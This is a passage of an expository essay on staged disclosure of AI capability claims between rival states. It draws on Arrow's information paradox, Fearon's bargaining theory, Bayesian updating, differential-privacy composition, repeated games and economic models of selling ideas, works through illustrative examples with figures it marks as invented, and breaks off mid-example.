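# Staged disclosure between rivals: building credibility for AI capability claims while information leaks

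## Why proving a capability to a rival is hard

Staged disclosure is the practice of revealing evidence of a capability in several steps, with the option to stop after each one. A state or an AI laboratory might use it to convince a rival that it has a capability when it fears that whatever it shows will help the rival copy that capability or defend against it. The problem is older than AI. Economists call it the disclosure paradox, or Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962 while at the RAND Corporation.

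### Arrow's paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of resources into invention. He treated invention as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because any buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and break the seller's monopoly. Arrow also described a "fundamental paradox" in which the buyer cannot know what the information is worth to him until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free.

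A seller could keep the information and use it himself, but Arrow pointed out that others might make better use of it. Property rights would resolve the paradox, since a buyer who had seen the idea would still have to pay to use it. Arrow doubted that the law could protect information that fully, because using it productively tends to reveal it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and nobody can clearly separate one item of information from related ones.

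The Wright brothers had this problem when they tried to sell the aeroplane. In January 1905, a little over a year after their first powered flight, they offered their machine to the US government. The War Department dismissed the offer as another crank letter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002). That December, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a fellow aviation pioneer, Wilbur Wright (1905) wrote that the price, which he had quoted to a French officer as $200,000, was less of a difficulty than "overcoming incredulity without showing so much of the machine" that it looked easy to duplicate. He would not show it to any government's attaché without some assurance of a sale, because he thought it was a bad time to bargain once the buyer already had part of the goods.

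According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the Wright brothers' solution was to refuse any demonstration before a contract was signed, and to write into the contract that the buyer owed nothing if the machine failed. Until then, they offered eyewitnesses and photographs. A French commission that visited Dayton in the spring of 1906 asked for a flight, did not get one, and went home convinced anyway. The sale fell through for other reasons. The crisis in Morocco that had made France want an aeroplane had passed, and the French asked for new terms that the Wrights refused. The US government still did not believe the brothers at the end of that year. So evidence that revealed very little could persuade some buyers but not all. The arrangement also depended on institutions that a seller can take for granted, such as the Paris bank that held the French deposit in escrow.

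### From a market to two rival states

A state can be in the same position as the inventor. Suppose a laboratory in state A has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in power-grid software, and A wants state B to know it. A wants something other than money from B. It may want B to drop a planned attack (deterrence), give way in a dispute (a concession), or sign a treaty limiting such models on terms that reflect how much A would be giving up (a deal). Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines why states reveal secret military capabilities in a crisis and identifies similar motives: a revelation can substitute for direct military action, lower the risk in brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

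If A merely announces the model, B has good reason to suspect a bluff. A could show B some of the flaws, but B would then repair them. A could also hand over the model for proper testing, but then B would have it too. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes the same problem with secret weapons. A state has to reveal them to impress an adversary, but the adversary can then take countermeasures. The paper argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is not unique and when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

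Secrecy would keep A's capability safe, but A may still want B to believe in it, because proving its strength would make a peaceful bargain easier to find. The standard argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is wasteful, so there is nearly always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two parties dispute $100, and a fight costs each of them $20. If the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side is certain it will win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Private information about strength can produce this disagreement. The two sides could in principle resolve it by talking, but each gains by exaggerating its strength to get better terms, and sometimes by hiding it to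 keep an advantage in battle.

AI increases the share of a state's strength that its rivals cannot see. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that outsiders can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity from satellite images but have much more trouble learning which algorithms run there and what the resulting models can do. The post also warns that openness can backfire, since a state that discovers how far ahead its rival is may become more frightened. Fearon's second explanation of war gives the reason. Both sides agree about their relative strength, but the rising state cannot bind itself to hold back once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to attack now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state in this situation that tries to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against the rival's sovereignty.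 Proving a capability does not ease the rival's fear and could easily turn it into a crisis. A has the strongest reason to want to be believed when B underestimates it and would settle if it knew better.

### Doubt and expropriation

Arrow's paradox combines two problems, and most remedies address only one. The recipient doubts the claim, which is a credibility problem. The recipient can also use what it sees without giving anything in return, which is an expropriation problem. Anton and Yao (2002) make the same distinction in *The Sale of Ideas*, calling doubt about quality "adverse selection" and the buyer's freedom to use the idea without paying a form of "moral hazard".

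The buyer's doubt and the risk of theft would each do a seller little harm alone. If nobody could steal the idea, the seller could remove the doubt by showing all of it. If the buyer already knew what the idea was worth, the seller could demand payment before showing anything. When both problems are present, the seller has to remove the doubt by showing material that the buyer can take.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the expropriation half with a small model. A seller holds information worth ω and reveals a portion of it, ω̂. A buyer gains ω̂ − P by paying a price P for that portion, or the full ω̂ by taking it without paying. Taking is better for the buyer at any positive price, so a seller who expects this reveals nothing and is left with α₀ω, where α₀ is the fraction of the value (at most 1) that he can realise on his own. Similarly, if state A reveals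 nothing, it can still use its capability in a war, but the capability deters nobody because nobody believes A has it.

The model assumes that the buyer learns the quality of the information only from the portion he can steal. The Wrights' photographs suggest that this isn't always true of rivals. The photographs did much to persuade the French commission, but would presumably have been poor instructions for building an aeroplane.

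Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows both halves of the problem between states. In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it also knew how much a decade of reform had improved its largely untested army. If Russia had known what Japan knew, it might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made it less likely to win. Fearon wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealment, and he offered this second point only as a plausible account of why such disagreements persist.

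Patents, trade-secret law and nondisclosure agreements address expropriation by letting an inventor sue. Anton and Yao note that strong enough rights would avoid the contracting problem altogether. Even within one country the protection is patchy because, as Stephenson and colleagues point out, it applies only after the misuse, which the inventor must then detect, prove and pay to litigate. Two laboratories in the same country have at least this protection, but rival states have no court that would award damages for what one learned at the other's demonstration. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but have no sheriff to make either keep the peace.

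### What a disclosure contains

Credibility here means the probability that B assigns to A's claim being true. The weakest evidence A can offer is a bare statement, which a state without the capability could make just as easily. Examples are the statement "Our model finds flaws in grid software" and a benchmark score that A's laboratory measured itself and no outsider can check. In Fearon's model, B should ignore such claims. If B softened its demands whenever it heard one, every state would make the claim regardless of its real strength, and B would learn nothing from it. Fearon allows for exceptions where making the statement requires a sacrifice, or where the two sides deal with each other often enough for reputations to form.

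Hard evidence is evidence that A can withhold but cannot fake. For example, B might send A a program that B's own engineers have hardened, and A might send back a working method of breaking in, which an impostor could not produce. But this evidence is hard only for the claim that A has some way of breaking into the program. It doesn't show whether a model found the method in an afternoon or thirty specialists found it in three months.

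Being able to prove a capability also affects how a rival interprets silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. When the defender is strong, the system has every incentive to reveal this, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker can therefore read silence as weakness, and on average the defender does worse than in the same game without the AI. This inference is less reliable when proof gives away part of the secret, because a strong state may also stay silent, and B cannot tell whether the state is weak or just being discreet.

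Leakage is whatever in a disclosure helps the recipient copy, counter or overtake the capability. When A returns the working break-in, B can patch the flaw, study the method and perhaps train its own model on it. B also learns that a model can do this kind of work at all, which helps it decide where to spend its money. Arrow recognized this last kind of leak, a feasibility leak. He wrote that if someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, an inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using the discovery too. Feasibility leaks complicate the split between doubt and expropriation, because a rival who believes a bare statement has already gained something from it. Leakage can also happen when rivals cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats the spread of sensitive information and the advance of dangerous capabilities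 as risks of joint safety research between rivals.

One way to measure leakage is by lead time, the time the recipient would need to match the capability. If B would have needed twenty-four months to build such a model and needs only twenty after the demonstration, the disclosure leaked four months. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a comparable quantity, the "breakout time" a state needs to make enough uranium for a bomb, from its stockpile and its enrichment plants. But AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that no mature science exists for predicting improvements in AI, so any figure for lead time is a rough guess. Lead time also misses countermeasures. If B patches a flaw after the demonstration, A can no longer exploit it, even though B is no closer to having its own model.

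In a staged disclosure, A might start with a flaw in old software that B has mostly retired, and watch how B responds. It might then reveal one flaw in a current system, and only later let B choose the target. The Georgetown research centre CSET argues that states can signal more credibly about AI when they consider how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. A resembles Anton and Yao's seller, who gives away part of an idea to signal the worth of the rest. Stopping early limits how much A gives away, but A cannot take back what it has already revealed. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates this with a spy who offers a list of names to the KGB. The buyers want to verify the names before they pay, but they cannot "unknow" the names once they have read them.

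Whether staging helps A therefore depends on whether B is persuaded before most of the secret is revealed. If the early steps do most to persuade B and the late ones reveal most of the secret, A can stop in between and benefit. If B remains unconvinced until it has seen the core of the method, staging only spreads the same loss over more meetings. There is also no court to enforce an agreement, so A and B might rely on reputation instead. Arrow thought that a buyer who cannot inspect information might judge it by how similar information had turned out in the past. B could likewise consider whether A's earlier claims had held up, and A could consider how B had treated earlier disclosures. It is unclear whether reputation can replace enforcement between rivals who may have a great deal to gain from a single betrayal.

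## How belief and leakage add up over a sequence of disclosures

Each step in a staged disclosure makes B more confident that A's claim is true and gives B more of the secret. B's confidence grows according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. There is no equally general rule for how leakage adds up, because that depends on how the parts of the particular secret fit together.

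### How belief grows

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose B puts a probability of 0.20 on A's claim to have a model that finds unknown flaws in power-grid software. (This example and its figures are invented.) The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. B then asks A to break into a program that B's engineers have hardened. A state that had the model would pass this test with probability 0.95. A bluffer would pass with probability 0.30, since it might employ good human specialists or get lucky. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and raises the odds to 0.79, which is a probability of 0.44.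 If A passes three more tests like it, B's belief rises to 0.71, then 0.89, then 0.96.

Each pass has the same likelihood ratio, but the four passes raise B's belief by 24, 27, 17 and 7 percentage points, and a fifth would add less than 3. Evidence changes B's belief most when B is undecided. Once B is nearly certain, even a lot more evidence changes it little.

Even if A has the model, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of four tests. A bluffer is fourteen times as likely to fail a given test as a state with the model (0.70 against 0.05), so if A passed three tests and failed the fourth, B's belief that A has the model would drop from 0.89 to 0.36.

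### When one trick passes every test

These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that a bluffer who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. This is often wrong. A bluffer with thirty specialists working behind the scenes, or a stolen list of flaws in that family of software, would pass the later tests the same way it passed the first. If bluffers and real owners who pass once are both sure to pass again, later tests have a likelihood ratio of 1 and B's belief stays at 0.44.

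Even a small chance of such a trick limits how confident B can become. Suppose B thinks that one bluffer in ten has a trick that beats every test of this kind. The probability that a bluffer passes the whole series then can't fall below 0.10, so the likelihood ratio for the series can't exceed 10. B's belief can't rise above 0.71, even after a thousand passes. To become more confident, B needs a test that defeats the trick, such as one with a deadline too short for human specialists to meet.

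Tests like that usually leak more information. Four break-ins to versions of the same program might reveal one technique. If A instead breaks into four unrelated programs of B's choosing, each within an hour, the results rule out many more tricks, but B also learns how fast the model works, how widely it can be applied and perhaps where it fails. A can't avoid this by repeating its least revealing demonstration, because B would be right to discount the repeats.

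### When to stop

Before taking another step, A has to weigh the belief it would gain against the information it would leak. Leakage could follow many patterns, but two simple ones are enough to show how much the pattern matters.

In the fixed-share pattern, each step reveals 10% of what is still secret. This might suit demonstrations that overlap, so that B learns a little less from each one than from the one before. In the jigsaw pattern, the pieces are worth more together than separately. A training recipe might fit this pattern if the choice of data is of little use without the matching training schedule. If the value lies in how pairs of pieces fit together, it grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces, so half the pieces give B only about a quarter of the value. The table compares the leakage in both patterns with how much belief A gains from four independent tests.

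| Tests passed | B's belief | Belief gained (points) | Fixed-share leakage: total (added) | Jigsaw leakage: total (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 24 | 10% (10) | 6% (6) |
| 2 | 0.71 | 27 | 19% (9) | 25% (19) |
| 3 | 0.89 | 17 | 27% (8) | 56% (31) |
| 4 | 0.96 | 7 | 34% (7) | 100% (44) |

If B would have needed 24 months to match the capability, A still has a lead of just under 16 months after four fixed-share steps, but no lead after four jigsaw steps.

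A should take another step only if the belief it adds is worth more to A than the secrecy it gives up. If A weighs a point of belief equally with a point of leakage, A should take about four steps under the fixed-share pattern. The fourth step's gain in belief barely covers its leakage, so the step isn't worth taking once A allows for the chance of failing. Under the jigsaw pattern, A should stop after two steps, because the third would add 17 points of belief and 31 points of leakage.

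The number of steps A should take depends on the exchange rate between belief and leakage. If a point of belief is worth only half a point of leakage to A, A should take three fixed-share steps or one jigsaw step. If it is worth two points, perhaps because war is close, A should still take four fixed-share steps but can now justify three jigsaw steps.

A should also look more than one step ahead. At an exchange rate of 0.4, A would never start if it judged each step separately, because the first fixed-share step gains 24 points of belief, worth 9.7 points of leakage, but leaks 10. The first two steps together gain belief worth 20.6 and leak only 19.

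A more serious complication is that B's belief may matter to A only when it changes what B does. Suppose B will call off an attack once it is at least 90% sure of A's claim. B then changes course only after the fourth test, so the first three don't help A unless it also runs the fourth. In the fixed-share pattern, A would reveal about a third of its secret to prevent the attack, which could be worthwhile. In the jigsaw pattern, it would have to reveal the whole secret, so A shouldn't begin unless preventing the attack is worth that much. If B needed to be only 70% sure, two tests would be enough in either pattern.

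### Composition theorems

The best-developed mathematics of cumulative leakage comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group with enough random noise that the results hardly depend on any one person's record. A parameter called ε (epsilon) limits the leakage. In the simplest version of the definition, if two databases differ only in whether they include one particular person, no published result may be more than e^ε times as probable under one database as under the other. This caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε, so leakage and belief can be measured on the same scale.

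*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) treats an observer as someone testing whether a person is in the database. The observer can raise a false alarm or miss a true case, and a small ε means that the observer cannot make both errors rare. At ε = 0.1, an observer who tolerates false alarms 5% of the time will miss at least 94% of true cases. B can make the same two errors when testing A's model. A bluffer passes 30% of the time, which is a false alarm, and a real owner fails 5% of the time, which is a missed detection. These rates correspond to an ε of about 2.6, so B learns much more from a single test about whether A has the model than anyone learns about one person from a typical private release.

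Composition theorems describe what happens when someone publishes many results from the same data. The simplest one adds up the epsilons. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Kairouz and colleagues also quote a tighter bound from earlier work, known as advanced composition. For k releases, the total is at most

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

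where δ is a small failure term. With δ at one in a million, the hundred releases come to about 6.3, and the likelihood ratio to about 550. Kairouz and colleagues then derived the exact limit, which works out at about 4.8 for the same case. These bounds hold even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, as B might choose its next target. Work on them continues. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes tighter results for releases that satisfy more than one privacy limit at once.

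Advanced composition gives a smaller total than simple addition because some results push the observer towards the truth and others push away from it, so the noise partly cancels out. Simple addition gives the total for the case in which every result pushes the same way. The failure term covers the rare runs in which nearly all the results push the same way.

A can't count on this saving. Its demonstrations contain no deliberate noise, since a failed break-in would prove nothing. They may not have a finite ε either. If a demonstration reveals a method that B could have seen only from a state with that exact secret, the likelihood ratio has no cap. Simple addition is therefore a safer guide for A than advanced composition, though it could still underestimate the leakage. A can still follow the differential privacy practice of setting a budget for the whole sequence before the first release,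 because steps that each look harmless can add up to a large loss.

### Reconstruction, and why know-how is different

Approximate totals are often unsafe to publish, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. They modelled a database as a list of n secret bits, one per person, and let an attacker ask how many people in a chosen subset have a 1. If the noise in the answers is smaller than the order of √n, the attacker can recover almost the whole list. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the database.

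*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why the attack works. The attacker looks for any list that is consistent with all the answers. A list that is wrong about many people would give a noticeably wrong total for some subset, so the answer for that subset rules it out. An attacker who can ask about every subset can recover 80% of the bits even if the answers have a 5% error. This takes 2^n questions, which is impractical for a large database, but a number of questions roughly proportional to n is enough when the noise is below the √n level.

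Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, say attacks of this type have an "all-or-nothing flavor". The attacker learns nothing until it has asked a number of questions proportional to the size of the database, and then it learns most of the secret at once. In this extreme form of the jigsaw pattern, a discloser watching for early signs of damage would see none until it was too late to stop. Dwork and Yekhanin also found an attack that works even when just under half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the rest are accurate enough, so mixing in some wildly wrong answers is not a reliable defence.

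These theorems don't apply directly to A's secret. The attacker in Dinur and Nissim's model knows how many bits are missing and which questions bear on them. B doesn't know how many ideas went into A's model, and some of them may be tacit skills that no answer would convey. One idea in a training method could also be worth more than all the others, whereas the bits in a database count equally. These differences make know-how harder to reconstruct, but it is easier in one respect, because B can fill gaps with its own research and test its guesses by building a model. Even for databases the result has limits. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published answers.

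A could adapt one defence that Cohen and colleagues discuss. The curator of a dataset could answer every question from a random half of the records, so that no attacker could reconstruct the other half, though the half in use would have no real protection. A could likewise draw all its demonstrations from a part of its know-how that it is prepared to lose. But such demonstrations would tend to resemble one another, and B might suspect that a single trick lay behind them all.

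### The mosaic argument

Intelligence agencies have long worried about jigsaw leakage, and American lawyers call the idea the mosaic theory. The legal forum Just Security calls it a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering. It quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who examined the theory in 2005, on how pieces of information "individually of limited or no utility" can become significant in combination. The US government has used the theory to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests, and has done so more often since the September 11 attacks. It argues that a document may be harmless on its own but would help an adversary who already holds related ones.

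Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that harmless pieces of information can be revealing when combined, but observes that people usually put this forward as an argument. Pozen thought the argument was inherently especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios, which interviewed him. An agency can concede that a document is harmless on its own and still refuse to release it, and a judge can't check the refusal without seeing the other pieces, which the agency will also want to keep secret.

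The same argument could block every step of a staged disclosure, since an official can always say that the next piece might complete B's picture. The official could make a better argument by naming the pieces B probably has and explaining what the new one would let B do with them. This could also show that a step is more dangerous than it looks, because B may already have learned a lot from publications, spies and former employees. If B already holds three of the four pieces in the jigsaw example, A's first demonstration is the one that leaks 44%.

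### The feasibility leak

Some leakage is unavoidable however carefully A designs its demonstrations. If A has built a model that finds flaws in grid software, then such a model can be built, so B must be at least as confident that the capability is feasible as it is that A has it. Any method that makes B 96% sure of A's claim also makes B at least 96% sure that its own engineers could in principle do the same. This holds even for a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why, because the claim A wants B to believe implies that the capability is feasible.

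How much this harms A depends on what B already believed. Suppose B initially saw a 50% chance that such a model was possible and, as before, a 20% chance that A had one. B's belief that the model is possible rises to 65% after one passed test and to 98% after four. If B had instead started out 95% sure, A would have little left to leak in this way. Feasibility leaks are therefore worst for capabilities that would surprise B, which are also the ones A most needs to prove it has.

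A feasibility leak may also happen all at once. If B would start its own programme once it was 60% sure that success was possible, the first test alone would trigger the programme, and later tests would add little to that particular loss. This changes the stopping rule. Suppose the first fixed-share step leaks 30 points instead of 10 because it triggers B's programme. At an exchange rate of one to one, A loses by stopping after that step, since it gains only 24 points of belief. A would do better to say nothing or to continue for at least another step or two, since three steps would gain 69 points of belief for 47 points of leakage.

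### Aumann and Maschler on using a secret

A may reveal its secret without a demonstration, by acting on it while B watches. The theory of how much to reveal in this way grew out of arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The publisher's abstract of Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) says the work was meant to tackle "the gradual disarmament problem", in which neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), one question they addressed was whether an informed player should use its information now and risk revealing it, or conceal it to gain more later.

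In the simplest version, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly. One of them knows which of several possible games it is. The other starts with a probability for each and sees its opponent's moves, but not the payoffs. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) adapts three examples from Aumann and Maschler. The payoffs below come from that paper, and the stories are added. In each story, B is the uninformed player and starts out thinking the two possible games are equally likely.

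- A can successfully attack only one of B's two power grids, and B can guard one grid at a time. A scores 1 if it attacks the vulnerable grid while B is guarding the other. If A always attacks the vulnerable grid, B soon works out which one it is and guards it from then on, so A gets nothing. If A ignores what it knows and picks a grid at random, it succeeds a quarter of the time. A should conceal.
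- A has two supply routes and knows that one is unsafe. It loses 1 if it uses the unsafe route while B is raiding it. A should always use the safe route. B will learn which route is unsafe but can't do anything with the knowledge.
- A is either strong or weak, and each side sends its forces north or south. If they meet, a strong A gains 1 in the north or 2 in the south, while a weak A loses 2 in the north or 1 in the south. If they don't meet, nobody gains. A does best to reveal part of what it knows.

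| Example | Average payoff if A conceals | Average payoff if A reveals everything | Best policy and its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable grid | 1/4 | 0 | Conceal: 1/4 |
| Unsafe route | −1/4 | 0 | Reveal: 0 |
| Strong or weak | 0 | 0 | Reveal strength half the time: 1/6 |

In the third example, a strong A tosses a coin at the start. On heads it shows B that it is strong, and on tails it behaves exactly as a weak A would, showing nothing. If A shows nothing, B's belief that A is strong falls from one half to one third. If B then plays its best strategy, a silent strong A gains 2/3 per round and a weak A loses 1/3. A silent A is twice as likely to be weak as strong, so its average gain is zero. A weak A would lose 2/3 per round if B knew it was weak, so it loses half as much because a strong A sometimes stays silent.

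Aumann and Maschler proved a general result that covers all three cases. It uses a graph of what A would earn per round by concealing its information, for each belief B might hold. A string stretched over the top of this graph traces what mathematicians call its concavification, and the string's height at B's starting belief is the most A can secure in the long run. Where the string touches the graph, A should conceal its information. Where the string runs above the graph, A should reveal just enough to move B's belief to one of the points where they touch. A can choose how widely to spread B's possible beliefs, but their average must equal B's starting belief. So no policy can always make B more confident that A is strong, because if showing strength raises B's belief, showing nothing has to lower it.

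The theorem also limits how much A can gain from clever timing. In a game of N rounds, A's average payoff can exceed the height of the string by at most a constant divided by √N, as Sorin explains. This limit is a tenth as large over 10,000 rounds as over 100. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) explains that, in games where concealment earns nothing, the informed player loses its advantage stage by stage because its past actions reveal what it knows.

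Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that A can play optimally in this model by making all its disclosures in the first round. The model therefore gives A a reason to reveal only part of its secret, but no reason to do so gradually. The case for staged disclosure has to rest on things the model leaves out, such as A's uncertainty about how B will respond or how much a demonstration will leak. The model also assumes that the players have nothing to gain from cooperating, whereas Fearon's bargainers both want to avoid a war. A's secret in the model is a fact about the situation, which B can respond to but cannot use to build a capability of its own. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) is among the papers that relax a different assumption, that players care only about their long-run average payoff.

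More than one rival may also be watching A. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, gives the example of the United States, which might want to hide the exact size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. The United States can't do both if each rival can see how it deals with the other. Pahl finds conditions under which the informed player still does as well as it would in two separate games, and an example in which it does worse. A should therefore count leakage to everyone who might see a demonstration, including states whose beliefs it doesn't want to change.

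### Secrets that age

Most secrets lose value over time, as rivals catch up or technology moves on. If B would match A's capability in 24 months without help, A loses at most 24 months of lead time by revealing all of it. Eighteen months later, A would lose at most six. If belief is still worth as much to A, this works like a change in the exchange rate. A point of belief that was worth half a point of leakage at the start is now worth two, because each point of leakage represents a quarter as much time. In the jigsaw example, A could justify three steps instead of one.

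Waiting has its own risk, because the crisis in which A needed to convince B may be over by then. B's belief can also become outdated. A demonstration shows what A could do on that day, but B may since have repaired the flaws that A's model exploited, or A may have abandoned the programme. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a version of Aumann and Maschler's game in which the secret changes at random and only the informed player sees it change. Without new evidence, the other player's belief drifts back towards a long-run average. If that average were 0.20 and the gap between it and B's belief halved every year, a belief of 0.96 after four successful tests would fall to 0.58 after one year and 0.39 after two.

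When the secret changes in this way, revealing everything in the first round is usually no longer the best policy. The informed player does best by alternating between staying silent, while the other side's belief drifts, and revealing enough to keep that belief out of the range where silence would serve it poorly. This gives a state in A's position a reason to spread out its demonstrations. It should also hold something back from the early ones, since it may have to convince B again.

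## Revealing part of a secret to prove the rest, and selling it in instalments

Leakage weakens the party that discloses, but it can also make the disclosure more convincing. Revealing part of a secret is evidence that there is more if doing so harms the discloser and someone with little else to reveal would gain less from it. Economists first applied this idea to single disclosures and later to a series of disclosures that a buyer pays for one at a time.

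### A sample of the secret

In Bhattacharya and Ritter's 1983 model, a firm wants investors to fund its research but can't prove how promising the research is, so it publishes part of what it knows. Competitors can use that part, which makes them more likely to succeed. Investors see that the firm is willing to help competitors in this way and conclude that it has something valuable left. As Anton and Yao describe the result, the firm then raises money on better terms. The firm doesn't have to worry that investors will take the idea, because they can't build the product themselves.

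In Anton and Yao's model, two rival firms are trying to develop a product, and an inventor with know-how that would improve their chances has to convince the same firms that could take the idea. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of success without the know-how and a 60% chance with all of it. The product is worth $100 million to a firm that develops it alone, and nothing to either firm if both succeed. (The formulas are Anton and Yao's, but the figures are invented.) The inventor reveals enough to raise both firms' chances to 40%, and they can use this part for free. They then bid for the rest, which only the winner will learn.

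The firms have to judge whether there is anything left to learn. An impostor whose know-how was good for only 40% could make the same disclosure and have nothing more to sell. The inventor can deal with this by posting a $10 million bond. The winning firm's contract then pays him about $73 million if that firm ends up with the product to itself, and he forfeits the bond if it doesn't. The real inventor has a 36% chance of collecting, because his buyer succeeds 60% of the time and the other firm, now at 40%, fails 60% of the time. On average he earns $20 million. The impostor's chance is 24%, so he averages $10 million. He would earn the same by revealing less and presenting himself accurately, so he gains nothing by posing as the real inventor.

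Without a bond, the contract could only reward success. On average, a payment of $56 million for success would still give the real inventor $20 million, but it would also give the impostor about $13 million at no risk to his own money. Anyone able to make the 40% disclosure would therefore make it, so it would prove only that the discloser knew the part he had revealed.

When the bond is small, impostors risk little money by posing, so the inventor has to reveal more. A larger disclosure excludes impostors who know too little to match it, and it leaves less of the secret for the firms to overpay for.

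| Bond | Chance of success after the free disclosure | Inventor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20% (he reveals nothing new) | $40 million |
| $15 million | 30% | $30 million |
| $10 million | 40% | $20 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $10 million |
| None | 60% (he reveals everything) | $0 |

An inventor with no savings may still be able to raise a bond. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, find that an inventor whose patent covers only part of his idea should sell that part first and use the proceeds as a bond when he sells the rest. Suppose the patent covers 5 of the inventor's 60 percentage points, and the firms expect an inventor like him to have 50 on average. If he starts with no money, he earns about $12.7 million by selling the patented part first and $12 million by selling everything together. Most of the benefit comes from having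 the patent, since he would earn nothing without it.

The 2005 paper also describes a strategy that needs no bond, from a model the two economists published in 1994. The inventor reveals everything to one firm, which then pays him not to tell its competitor. His threat to tell the competitor is credible because it would also pay him for the idea.

A firm can also disclose a result to make a rival give up. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, models a research race in which the leader has an interim result and the follower doesn't yet. If the leader discloses it, the follower can close part of the gap. But the disclosure also shows that the leader intends to continue, since a firm about to quit wouldn't pay even the small cost of publishing. The follower may then decide that finishing isn't worth the expense.

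Suppose interim results range from 0 to 1, finishing costs 0.5, and each firm keeps 80% of its innovation's value if both finish. If disclosure lets the follower close half the gap, Gill's equations imply that the leader abandons the project when its result is below about 0.18, discloses when it is between 0.18 and 0.31, and continues without disclosing when it is higher. If disclosure closes only 30% of the gap, the leader discloses results up to about 0.41.

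The leaders with the best results stay silent because disclosure would give the most away. A follower that sees no disclosure could therefore be facing a very strong leader or one that has quit. In a harsher market, leaders might not disclose anything, because the follower already assumes that the leader will continue and seeing the results could only help the follower.

Gill suggests Boeing's 7E7 airliner as a possible real case. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, gave the aircraft a development designation the following month, and revealed in June 2003 that it would make most of the structure from composite materials. Announcements without results are easier to fake, and Gill quotes a complaint from competitors that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed.

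### Paying for proof one test at a time

In all of these models the discloser reveals its sample all at once. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) examines a seller who can divide the proof into small pieces. The seller is an agent who may or may not be competent, and the buyer is a firm considering hiring her. She can prove her competence, but once the firm has seen the proof it has no reason to pay her for it. An earlier version of the paper describes the evidence as hard and divisible, and assumes the seller has no property rights in it.

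A simplified version with invented figures shows why dividing the proof helps her. The firm gains 1 if it hires a competent agent and loses γ if it hires an incompetent one. If p is the probability that she is competent, hiring her is worth

p − (1 − p)γ.

Suppose γ is 1/3 and p is 0.25. Hiring the agent is then worth zero to the firm, so it is indifferent between hiring her and not. She offers tests that a competent agent always passes. The firm has to pay before each test, because it would have no reason to pay once it had the result. It pays what the test is worth to it, and if it refuses, she offers no more tests.

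From this starting point, each test is worth γ times the chance that the agent fails it, because a failure saves the firm from a hire that would have cost it γ. Suppose she sells a single test that every incompetent agent fails. The chance of failure is 75%, so the firm pays 0.25. Competent and incompetent agents both earn this amount, because the firm pays before it sees the result.

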